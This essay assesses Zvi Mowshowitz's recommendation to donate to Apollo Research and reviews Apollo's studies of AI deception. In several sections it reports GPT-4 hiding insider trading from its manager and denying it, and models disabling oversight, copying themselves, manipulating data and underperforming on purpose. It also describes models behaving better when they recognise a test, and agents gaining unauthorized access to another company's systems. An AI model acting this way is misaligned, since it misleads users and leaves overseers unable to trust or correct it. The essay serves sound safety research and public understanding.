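# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 recommendation to donate to Apollo Research

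## What the entry says and how much checking lay behind it

Apollo Research, founded in 2023 and led by Marius Hobbhahn, is a London organization that tests AI models for deception. In November 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz included it in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, a long guide for people who want to donate but do not know where. Apollo's entry consists of a few labelled fields, three sentences of reasoning and an email address for donors.

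Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter about AI developments. Anonymous donors support him on terms that leave him free to write what he likes. He also runs Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit, and he put Balsa and himself at the top of his list. He focuses his giving on groups that might help prevent AI from killing everyone, though he told readers to substitute their own priorities. In November 2026, he gave thanks that people now trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

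### Evaluation, strategic deception and scheming

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Apollo's evaluations concentrate on strategic deception and scheming. In strategic deception, a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. In scheming, a model covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, while appearing to comply.

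Suppose a company has a model keep its accounts. If the model adds up a column wrongly and reports a profit that does not exist, that is an honest error, because the report was not aimed at making anyone believe something false. If the model has the right total but reports a higher one so that a manager will approve a purchase, that is strategic deception, even if it happens in a single message.

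Scheming usually takes longer. A model might, for example, acquire the goal of sending business to one supplier, though nobody asked it to. For months it could keep the books correctly and answer every question, while tilting small choices toward that supplier where no one is likely to look. On most days it may not lie at all, so a manager who checks its statements one at a time could miss the scheming. An evaluation for this might give the model an invented company's accounts and a reason to mislead, then record what it does.

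### How the guide came about

The guide grew out of Mowshowitz's work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. SFF invites outsiders, called recommenders, to assess the applicants. Mowshowitz explained in the guide's second edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, that Tallinn wanted to be able to say truthfully that the decisions were out of his hands, so that he would not have to wonder whether the people he talked to were after his money.

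The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that twelve recommenders took part in the 2024 round, six on a Main Track, three on a Fairness Track and three, including Mowshowitz, on a Freedom Track. For each application, recommenders specified a "marginal utility function", a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at that organization, given how much it had already received. The curve falls steeply if, for example, the first $100,000 would pay for a researcher the group badly needs and the next $500,000 for things it could do without. The recommenders adjusted their curves as they talked to one another. Tallinn entered curves for how far he would defer to each recommender. The process used both sets of curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could then make final changes.

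This was the second time Mowshowitz had served. In 2021 he thought few of the opportunities were good, and he wrote about the round mainly to explain the process and attract applicants. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, of consistently higher quality, and nearly all the applicants wanted to grow. So he wrote the new post mainly about the organizations, for donors outside SFF.

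### The entry and its argument

Mowshowitz placed Apollo among groups doing machine-learning alignment research, which is technical work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He listed its focus as evaluations, especially for deception, with some governance work and some interpretability (the study of how models work internally). He named Hobbhahn as its leader and entered "High" for both "Funding Needed" and "Confidence Level".

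On the guide's funding scale, "High" means that an organization could probably make good use of more than about $2 million, "Medium" runs from about $250,000 to $2 million, and "Low" covers anything smaller. Mowshowitz reserved "High" funding for groups he was confident could absorb more money as they expanded. On the confidence scale, "High" means he had enough information to be confident that the organization is at least a good pick. He declined to rank anyone precisely, and six of the eleven groups in Apollo's category received "High" confidence. Even "Low" confidence counted as praise, because most SFF applicants did not make the guide.

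The three sentences of reasoning pack in a good deal. Laid out as an argument, they run roughly like this:

1. Testing AI models for deception is an excellent thing to focus on, because it is one of the likeliest ways to produce "fire alarms", demonstrations of AI danger that make people sit up and notice.
2. Apollo's first year seems to have gone well. One example is its presentation at the British AI safety summit, which showed that language models can strategically deceive their users when under pressure.
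3. Apollo will need serious funding to do the whole job.
4. The job is highly legible, meaning that an outside donor can easily understand it, check it and justify paying for it. With luck this will help Apollo to raise the money.
5. Therefore Apollo is at least a good pick for a donor who shares these aims.

The argument also needs other premises, chiefly that warnings people notice lead to better decisions. People can notice a danger and do nothing, or react to it badly. Mowshowitz does not defend this premise in the Apollo entry, but he comes close to doing so elsewhere. In the entry for Palisade Research, which demonstrates AI capabilities to decision makers, he reports from his own conversations with national security people that one has to be as concrete and specific as possible. A year later, writing about CivAI, which also makes demonstrations, he presumed that people who notice a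 danger will ask better questions and keep going, but in the same paragraph he worried about "drawing eyes to the wrong prize". He seems to treat the premise as a working assumption supported by his own experience, and he offers no measurement of it.

A second missing premise is that behavior in a staged test is evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, or of how later models will behave. An alarm is useful only if that is true. An audience may find a misleading demonstration just as striking as a sound one.

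The argument also assumes that a good first year predicts good work later, when the organization is larger and has more money. Mowshowitz partly answers this in his general advice to donors, which is to reward exceptional past work beyond the expected value of the next project, and not to make groups prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. For a donor who accepts that advice, a very good first year is some reason to give even if it predicts little.

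The fourth premise is in tension with the conclusion. Elsewhere in the guide, Mowshowitz says that the best legible opportunities are "probably getting funded" already, and that donors should be most excited about causes that are legible to them but not to others. If Apollo's work is so legible that large donors are likely to pay for it, a reader with $500 has less reason to send it there. Mowshowitz rightly presents legibility as good for Apollo, but he does not say what it implies for the reader. He does warn donors against asking only what one more dollar will do, since that rewards organizations for putting their most important work at risk. The more a donor accepts that warning, the less the fourth premise weakens the recommendation.

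### What "High" confidence can mean

Mowshowitz wrote that the SFF process left recommenders very short of time. He put in well over the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, and he called substantial reliance on heuristics inevitable. He advised readers considering a large donation to assume that no organization got as much attention as it deserved, unless he already knew it from elsewhere.

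Mowshowitz wrote that he had not investigated Apollo's category deeply beyond what he already knew. His funds at SFF were limited, and he had decided that directly supporting research was not a high enough priority, partly because the work was legible enough for others to fund.

The figures from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fit that account. Of the $3.29 million the Freedom Track recommended, about $41,000 was for the eight groups from Mowshowitz's alignment research category that appear in the published list, with nothing for Apollo, whose SFF money came from elsewhere in the round. This is weak evidence about his view of Apollo, because each of the track's figures reflects three recommenders' views, and the track also recommended nothing for Palisade, which he praised warmly in the guide.

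Mowshowitz's "High" confidence in Apollo looks most like a judgment that backing the group is a sensible bet for someone who shares its aims. He gave the same rating to METR, which also runs evaluations, while stating that it needed no money, so the rating cannot mean that a gift would fill a funding gap. He also gave it to the Topos Institute, which works on mathematics for alignment, while writing that the work likely amounts to nothing, so the rating is not a forecast of success either. He followed the field closely but, by his own account, had done little new investigation of research groups.

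Some other entries give more detail about Mowshowitz's evidence and checking. For Timaeus, an interpretability group, he named researchers who had praised it. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, he asked a trusted source with experience in the UK government. He gave FAR AI, another alignment research group, only a "Medium", explaining that his verification was secondhand. The 2024 Apollo entry has no such detail. He names only one piece of evidence, the summit presentation, so a donor who wanted to test the recommendation would have to start there.

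Mowshowitz told people giving substantial sums to do research in proportion to the gift, and told small donors not to let a lack of research stop them. A label like this is probably about enough vetting for a $100 donation, but for someone who could fill the kind of need that "High" funding describes, it is a reason to start researching.

### The entry a year later

The second edition came out in November 2025, after Mowshowitz had served in a third SFF round.

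| Field | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Evaluations, especially versus deception, some interpretability and governance | Scheming, evaluations, and governance |
| Leader | Marius Hobbhahn | Marius Hobbhahn |
| Funding needed | High (more than about $2 million) | Medium (about $250,000 to $2 million) |
| Confidence | High | High |
| Reasoning | Three sentences | The same three sentences, then two new ones |

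Mowshowitz kept the 2024 thresholds, so the lower funding rating does not come from a change of scale. Apollo's rating fell even though, as he remarked, many more organizations now fell into the "High" band. He did not explain the lower rating or comment on the new focus line, which omits interpretability and lists scheming first.

In the two added sentences, Mowshowitz passes on two papers that Apollo suggested reading and writes that he can verify that Apollo is "the real deal" and doing the work. This is the only statement about verification in either version of the entry, and it makes the second version stronger, though he does not say how he verified this. The new edition also says that his confidence would be somewhat lower where he had last investigated a group in 2024 and had heard nothing since; Apollo stayed at "High".

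Mowshowitz also kept the older reasoning word for word. He left in "Their first year seems to have gone well," although Apollo was by then more than two years old, and the summit presentation was still the only achievement he described. He also kept the sentence about serious funding, though the rating was now lower. He did update some other entries, writing that he had confirmed in 2025 that his case for Timaeus still held, and that he had since seen Palisade's demonstrations in action several times.

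One unrevised sentence does not show much, though, because the guide covers many organizations and its parts do not always agree. In the entry for the Existential Risk Observatory, for instance, Mowshowitz says he has moved the group down to low confidence, but the rating above still reads "Medium". It is safer to infer only that a donor in 2025 had his renewed assurance that Apollo was doing real work, and a description of its record that was a year out of date.

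There was no third edition of the guide. On December 1, 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* that he had not had time to renew it that season, and he offered a shorter update on his top picks instead.

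## The insider-trading demonstration and Apollo's first year

Mowshowitz cites one achievement from Apollo's first year, a demonstration at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Apollo researchers Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play a stock trader. In most runs it illegally traded on an insider tip and hid the reason from its manager. They published the experiment as *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

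### How the experiment worked

GPT-4 played Alpha, an automated trading system at a fictional firm called WhiteStone. Alpha could request market analysis, message colleagues and trade shares, and it had to explain each trade to its manager, Amy. It also wrote private reasoning before it acted. The simulation was entirely in text and involved no real market.

According to Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure*, the researchers applied pressure in three ways. Alpha's manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed a much stronger quarter. Alpha then searched for low- and medium-risk trades but found none, because the researchers had rigged the search. Finally, a colleague sent an email predicting a downturn.

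Alpha also received a tip about an unannounced merger and a clear signal that management disapproved of insider trading. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, the model acknowledged that it should not use the tip. After another message about the firm's troubles, it concluded that the risk of not acting "seems to outweigh the insider trading risk" and bought the shares.

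Nobody had told GPT-4 to make the trade or to lie about it, but in some runs its private reasoning contained an explicit plan to do so. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary of the research published by DeepLearning.AI, gives an example in which the model wrote that it had to tell Amy about the trade but "avoid any reference to the insider information." When the model concealed the tip, the researchers asked it directly whether it had known about the merger beforehand.

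GPT-4 bought the tipped stock in about 75% of 300 sampled completions, and it hid the role of the tip in about 78% of those trades. When questioned after hiding it, GPT-4 denied having known about the merger about 88% of the time. It therefore made the trade, hid the tip and denied knowing about the merger in roughly half of all runs.

The researchers then changed the setup. The first two columns of figures below come from the DeepLearning.AI summary, and multiplying them gives the last.

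| Version of the scenario | Runs with an insider trade | Trades where the model hid the tip | Runs with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 75% | about 78% | about 59% |
| Instructions discourage illegal trading | about 8% | about 95% | about 8% |
| No email about the firm's poor performance | 10% | 61% | about 6% |
| No emails about poor performance and no failed trades | 0% | none to hide | 0% |

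In the second row, discouraging illegal trades led to far fewer of them, so a manager at this firm would have been deceived much less often. The model concealed a larger share of the illegal trades it did make, 95% instead of 78%, but this may only mean that a model that breaks an explicit rule has more reason to hide it.

The published accounts differ on the last row. Live Science reported that no version reduced insider trading or deception to zero, even when the researchers strongly discouraged lying. In both accounts, GPT-4's behavior depended heavily on pressure and instructions.

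### What the rates can show

The 75% figure is how often GPT-4 misbehaved in a situation that Apollo had searched for, not how often it misbehaves in general. Hobbhahn told the BBC that such scenarios were "hard-ish to find" and that in most situations models would not act this way, which he found "a little bit soothing."

If a tester tries a hundred situations, finds one in which a model lies, and runs that one 300 times, the result shows that the model can lie without instructions to do so. That matters when a developer has trained the model to be honest and harmless, because it means the training failed in at least one situation. But the high rate of lying doesn't show how the model behaves in the other 99. Scheurer and colleagues limited their claims in about this way. They called the work a demonstration in "a single scenario" and declined to draw firm conclusions about how likely models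 are to lie in real use.

The pressure was built into the scenario, but I don't think this counts for much against the result, since the paper's title mentions the pressure and the paper reports what happened without it. Real firms also have bad quarters and worried managers. A better objection is that the pressure, the tip and the lack of good alternatives all arrived together, which must be rarer than any one of them.

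Later researchers found similar insider trading and deception in models other than GPT-4. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues adapted the scenario for seven openly downloadable models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and tried five kinds of pressure, with 100 trials of each combination. Models working alone made the insider trade in 35.4% of runs, and in most of those (31.0% of all runs) they also concealed the tip and kept up the deception under questioning. Teams of three models made the trade in 68.2% of runs.

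These averages are not comparable with the figure for GPT-4, because they depend on which instructions and pressures the researchers chose to include. They also come from the same basic scenario, so they do little to address the worry that it is artificial. But Onyame and colleagues found that training on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, cut the teams' trading rate nearly in half, to 37%. The weakness therefore seems like something developers can work on. The original percentages describe one 2023 model in one situation, and are a poor guide to the models people use now.

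### Whether it was strategic deception

GPT-4's behavior appears to fit the definition of strategic deception. Amy was meant to believe that the trade was based on public information, and in some runs, before writing to her, the model wrote down a plan to leave out the tip.

Hobbhahn told the BBC that the behavior was "not consistent or strategic in any sense" and was "more of an accident." But his paper's title includes the word "strategically", and Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the behavior as occurring "consistently". He was probably using the words differently. The behavior was consistent across repeated runs of one scenario, and it was strategic because the message had a purpose. Hobbhahn seems to have been denying that GPT-4 was plotting across many situations, which would be closer to scheming. The model's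 users had given it the task of making money for the firm, and it hid only the forbidden means it used to do so.

The most developed objection is that GPT-4 was playing a role. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the prompt supplied both the role and the objective, so the model may just have continued a story about a crooked trader. He adds that the researchers counted sampled outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a program then picks one partly at random, so a lie can appear even when the model gave the truth a higher probability. Once a lie is in the transcript, it influences everything the model writes next.

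Shkolnikov tested some of this on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, by measuring how strongly they favored each answer before either was picked. He placed them in the stock-trading story and asked whether they had received non-public information. Amy already knew about the tip in only one of the story's two versions. If a model were only repeating a learned script, her knowledge should make little difference. But the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when Amy did not know. This is evidence for the part of the definition that is hardest to establish, that the false answer has something to do with what the listener will believe. With negatively framed questions, however, the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

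His other results favor the role-play reading. In a comparison he treats as exploratory, telling the models to maximize returns made them conceal more, even when concealment would lose the gains. That behavior fits a character who is supposed to be shady better than a trader who wants the money. He also found that giving the models a reason to hide the tip produced much less concealment than spelling out the tactic, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. He concludes that such experiments cannot show that a deceptive objective originated in the model.

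I think Shkolnikov is right about that, but Apollo's result holds either way. A manager who receives a false report has been misled whether the model has its own goals or is playing a role, and companies do give models roles and objectives. Apollo's claim was also modest. It presented the demonstration as a case of AI adopting strategies people do not endorse "in pursuit of being helpful to humans." The objection is stronger against anyone who treats the demonstration as evidence that models are developing hidden aims, since the trading scenario is only suggestive of that.

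### Who noticed

Apollo was about five months old when leaders from governments, AI companies and civil society saw its result at the summit on November 1, 2023. That was an unusually senior audience for such a new group. According to the BBC, members of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, an Apollo partner, gave the demonstration. Mowshowitz calls it Apollo's presentation, which is fair in the sense that the research was Apollo's.

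The press picked it up quickly. Two days later, in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*, Hogg (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the bot had thought the risk was worth taking to help the company. At the end of the month, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine discussed it in part of his newsletter, *The Robots Will Insider Trade* (Levine, 2023). He called it "a very human form of AI misalignment" and joked that the worst a superhuman AI might do is some light securities fraud. The experiment was well chosen because, as he noted, it is hard to safely simulate a model that might murder someone, but easy to build a trading game with a tempting tip in it. Readers can also see what the model did wrong without knowing any machine learning.

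In February 2024, the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices insider trading, raised the risk of AI deception in a speech at Yale Law School. In *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gensler (2024) asked whether firms' safeguards took into account that AI models "may strategically deceive users," and cited the Apollo paper in a footnote. He mentioned deception in one clause of the long speech, alongside hallucination and the difficulty of explaining what models do. He argued that the people who deploy a model are responsible for guarding against such problems.

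The demonstration did get people's attention, which is what Mowshowitz wanted from a fire alarm, but there is less evidence that it changed what anyone did. Gensler used it to illustrate a duty he thought firms already had. Apollo shared the findings with OpenAI, which had made the model, and Hobbhahn's impression was that they were "not a huge update" for OpenAI.

### The rest of the year

Apollo Research (2024) published its own assessment of its first year at the end of May, about six months before Mowshowitz's guide. Donors have reason to read it cautiously, since Apollo was assessing itself and included an appeal for funding, but it covers a good deal that Mowshowitz leaves out.

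The most persuasive items are Apollo's work for outside organizations, which had their own reasons to want it done well. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, hired Apollo to help build evaluations of models' ability to deceive. Apollo also red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service before its launch, looking for ways it could go wrong. Fine-tuning lets customers train an existing model further on their own data, which can weaken the developer's safeguards. Apollo also advised an AI company it does not name on the part of the company's safety policy that deals with deceptive models. A government institute and a leading developer had both found a use for a very new group, though this does not show how good the work was.

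Apollo also did work that mattered only later. It wrote software for running evaluations at scale, contributed to a benchmark that tests models' knowledge of their own situation, and published a guide for newcomers. Its small governance team answered requests for information from bodies in the United States, Singapore and the United Nations.

Apollo's interpretability results were more mixed. Apollo counts three papers by the team. One improved a method for breaking a network's internal activity into features that people can study separately. The other two came from a single ambitious project and presented a theory of how to find the parts of a network that matter to its computation, along with a technique based on that theory, the Local Interaction Basis. The technique was meant to redescribe a network's internal activity so that the relevant features stand out and each interacts with only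 a few others. If it worked, researchers could trace a model's behavior through a manageable number of steps, which would be very useful for detecting deception. Apollo reported that the empirical results were mostly negative.

Negative results are a normal part of research, and publishing them spares other people from repeating the work. Apollo still thought the theory might be useful, but admitted it had handled the project badly by moving on to large models before it was sure its ideas worked on toy ones. It had tried to invent both a framework and a technique from scratch in about nine months, which made it hard to check the parts separately.

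Much the same thing happened in a project on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. Apollo set out to show, from start to finish, how training a model only on outcomes could make it deceptive. The project turned out to be far too large, so the team narrowed it to one small part of the question.

Apollo also admitted two problems with how it got feedback. For its first six months it kept its interpretability work private, because it feared that publishing would help others build more capable AI. It later judged that the lack of outside criticism had done more harm than it expected, though it remained unsure whether the decision was wrong given what it knew then. It also had no official advisers for its first nine months, only informal conversations with experts, and called this a mistake. By April 2024 it had three: Tom McGrath, Owain Evans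 and Daniel Kokotajlo. These two problems probably made the first two worse, since a regular outside critic might have said that the projects were too big.

On this evidence, "seems to have gone well" is a fair description of the year, and the hedge is warranted. Apollo did best at evaluations, the work Mowshowitz recommended it for. Its clearest disappointment was in interpretability, which he listed as a secondary focus.

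### What Mowshowitz used

Mowshowitz describes the summit demonstration as showing that language models "can strategically deceive their primary users when put under pressure." This matches the wording of Apollo's May 2024 account almost exactly, including the word "primary", which is not in the paper's title. He may have taken it from that account, or from similar text that Apollo sent to funders. The description is accurate as a claim about what a model can do, but the experiment tested only GPT-4, and he gives no rates and none of the paper's caveats.

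He does not mention the government contract or the work for OpenAI, which would have strengthened his case. A striking demonstration shows that a group can get attention, but a contract to build evaluations is better evidence that people who understand the subject trust it to do the work. He also leaves out the negative result and the admitted mistakes, which is understandable in a three-sentence entry. I doubt they would have changed his rating, but they would have mattered to someone considering a large donation, because a group that has just taken on too much may do so again with a bigger budget. Such a donor would have wanted to ask Hobbhahn how Apollo now decides when to scale back a project.

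## Whether Apollo's later findings worked as warnings

Mowshowitz's case for Apollo rests mostly on "fire alarms", warnings that people notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the phrase in a more demanding sense in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where he argued that an alarm's main function is to make it socially acceptable to act.

Yudkowsky drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a waiting room. Three quarters of the people sitting alone reported it. Only a tenth did when they sat with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it. People who see smoke look at one another, see calm faces and stay put. When an alarm sounds, everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. Yudkowsky expected no such signal before AI became as capable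 as people.

A finding can therefore be a fire alarm in Mowshowitz's sense but not in Yudkowsky's, if people notice it and don't act. A false alarm can also prompt people to act just as effectively as a true one, so we need to ask whether Apollo's findings were sound, whether people noticed them, and whether anyone acted differently as a result.

Apollo had its own theory of how attention would lead to action. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), Apollo Research argued that demonstrations would shift the burden of proof to AI companies. As long as deceptive AI is hypothetical, anyone who worries about it has to show it could happen. Once a tester has produced an example, people can reasonably ask a company how it knows its own model is different.

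### The December 2024 study

Days after Mowshowitz's guide came out, Apollo published its best-known work since the trading experiment, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2024). "In-context" means that the model learns both its goal and that its developers want something else from material it is given during the test. The study does not examine whether training gave the model hidden goals.

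The researchers ran six kinds of test on six models. In each test, they gave the model a goal to pursue as an agent and let it discover a reason to scheme. They measured, for example, whether the model would try to switch off oversight, copy itself to another server, alter data in its own favor or deliberately do badly on an exam. Every model except GPT-4o schemed in at least one kind of test. The five that did were OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

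The rates varied widely. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, the company's published account of the model's testing, o1 tried to disable oversight in 5% of runs, tried to copy itself in 2%, and manipulated data in 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the clearest contrast, getting 99% of a set of arithmetic problems right when it had reason to do well and 34% when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability.

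In most tests, the researchers instructed the model to achieve its goal at all costs. This wording is the study's obvious weakness, so they also ran tests without it. Scheming became rare but did not disappear. Even with no goal in its instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed on purpose, apparently to stay useful to people, an aim it must have acquired in training.

When the researchers questioned o1 after it had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. An honest mistake would not usually persist under such questioning, so this supports calling the behavior strategic. The study is sound evidence that these models could scheme, but little evidence of how often they would do so at work, where few employers tell an assistant to pursue one goal above all else.

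### Training against scheming

In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. In deliberative alignment, developers write down principles and train a model to reason about them before it acts. The principles in this study prohibited the model from deceiving people or acting covertly, and required it to report conflicts openly.

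Real scheming is hard to detect, so the researchers measured a broader category they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test. They tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations. They chose situations unlike those used in the training, so a model that had only memorized its training examples should have done badly.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
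|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell about thirtyfold. The researchers also applied the new training to a model they had previously trained to pursue a hidden goal. This largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, though further probing still revealed misbehavior.

These figures are hard to interpret because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test of their alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it.

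Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real situations and in 1% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes one test in ten, its overall rate is 9.1%. If training then teaches it to recognize nine in ten and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 1.9%, but the model is just as dangerous as before in a situation it believes is real.

If o3 had still behaved as before whenever it failed to recognize a test, it would have had to recognize at least 97% of tests for its rate to fall to 0.4%. This is not impossible, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down, but the training probably changed some of the behavior too. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested may account for part of the fall.

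Later work makes the problem look worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about such features of the situation over the course of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards outputs that score well. That training was meant to improve the models' abilities, not to teach them to spot tests.

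### The comparison with talking apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made the most substantial criticism of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the renamed government body that had hired Apollo in its first year. *Lessons from a Chimp* compared research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace's team taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, but after studying the videotapes, Terrace concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

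Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in the study of scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often without a comparison condition to show what the model does when it has no reason to scheme. They describe outputs in words such as "pretends" and "wants", and so assume what the experiment should establish. They also lack a clear theory of what scheming is and what would count as evidence against it. Summerfield and colleagues want the research to continue with better methods.

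Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Apollo's two studies. One directly compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arithmetic scores when it had a reason to underperform with its scores when it didn't. The 2025 study reports rates over many environments and manipulates awareness instead of only observing it. A single well-documented case also has some value, as in the trading experiment, and one real sentence from Nim would have had some too.

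The complaint about theory is harder to answer, and Apollo has supplied some evidence for it. A research note listed on Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* page reports that its tests of "precursors", the simpler abilities that scheming seems to require, had limited power to predict results in its scheming tests. If a group's idea of what scheming requires predicts its own test results poorly, the group has little basis for predicting what a new model will do in an office.

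In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research also acknowledged that "we have not yet seen the emergence of schemers in the wild". By "schemers" it means models that hold fairly stable, ambitious goals of their own and hide them from their developers.

### Who noticed

The 2024 study got wide attention, including coverage in *TIME* that Apollo Research (2024) linked to in its eighteen-month update. The update also reported expanded partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. It is dated eight days after the study, so the partnerships must mostly have had other causes. Earlier that year, Apollo Research had reported that experts cited the trading experiment at the AI Insight Forum, a series of US Senate discussions.

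The developers' attention to Apollo's findings is easier to trace. Apollo Research lists sixteen assessments that appeared in developers' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026: twelve for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Some of the main findings follow.

| Date | Model | What Apollo reported |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
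| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Capable of basic in-context scheming |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, early version | More strategic deception than any frontier model Apollo had studied |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deliberate underperformance and strong evaluation awareness |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment; Apollo declined to give one |
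| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models |

In December 2025, Apollo still said that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it later said only that it had found no evidence of substantially more risk than in the older models it compared them with, which is reassuring only to someone who already trusts those models.

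The missing assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 may be the most informative entry. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw nothing egregious in early testing but expected to learn little without much more work, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore issued no assessment, whereas it had reported earlier results with evaluation awareness as a caveat.

### What changed

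The clearest change in company practice is that companies now let outsiders test models for scheming before release. In July 2026, Apollo Research said it had been very uncertain two years earlier whether such testing would catch on, but that it had since largely become standard practice. Other groups also pressed for this, so Apollo deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI also worked with Apollo to train models against scheming, which is close to the response one would hope for after a good warning.

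There is much less evidence that a finding by Apollo stopped or delayed a model. The nearest case is the early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported in its system card that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic had also seen the problem in its own tests, so it might have done the same without Apollo.

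Apollo reached its most prominent audience on September 30, 2026, when Hobbhahn testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, his account of the day, Hobbhahn (2026) described scheming as a new kind of insider threat and argued that AI abilities were growing faster than alignment. One of his examples was that Claude had made the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

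The senators had a more immediate reason to meet. In July, OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident "loomed large" over the hearing, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Josh Hawley, who chaired the subcommittee, asked why developers should not have to pay for damage their systems cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

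The Hugging Face incident looks more like an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense than anything else that happened in these two years. Within months, company leaders were publicly calling for slower development and promising outside evaluators far more access. Apollo's demonstrations had not produced a comparable response. They may still have helped, though not quite in the way Mowshowitz described. Apollo had spent three years developing ways to study this kind of danger, so it had something to offer when people suddenly wanted to act.

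### Why Apollo put evaluations second

By May 2026, evaluations were no longer Apollo's first research priority. Apollo Research (2026) wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that its agenda had shifted to a "science of scheming", the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. It said that evaluations of today's models suggest hypotheses but "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

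Apollo worries about longer training because developers who reward models for completing tasks with many steps may also reward subtle rule-breaking or manipulation that gets results. More capable models will also reason more about who is watching them, and Apollo had found that models look better aligned when they do. Apollo is therefore studying whether misalignment grows as training gets longer, and whether attempts to train it away will fail.

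A July 2026 result gives this some support. On its research page, Apollo Research reports that visible misbehavior is falling in the most advanced models, but that the kind of reinforcement learning developers use in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Because such a model acts on what it believes will be rewarded, it would behave well in a test but might behave badly elsewhere.

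This also explains why Apollo wants to examine training itself. In July 2026, it argued that a scheming model escapes detection in its finished form only if it both chooses well when to misbehave and reasons in a way too obscure for people to follow. Both conditions could become true late in training, so a tester might see the problem in an earlier saved version, or "checkpoint", and miss it in the final one. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely.

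It proposes three kinds of inspection, each of which would answer something the others leave open:

- Testers could run evaluations on checkpoints, to see whether a worrying tendency appeared and then vanished.
- They could inspect the training data, to see whether the developer had actually been rewarding that tendency.
- They could review the developer's decisions. A company that sees alarming reasoning and responds by training on nicer-looking examples may, after enough rounds, have taught the model to hide the reasoning.

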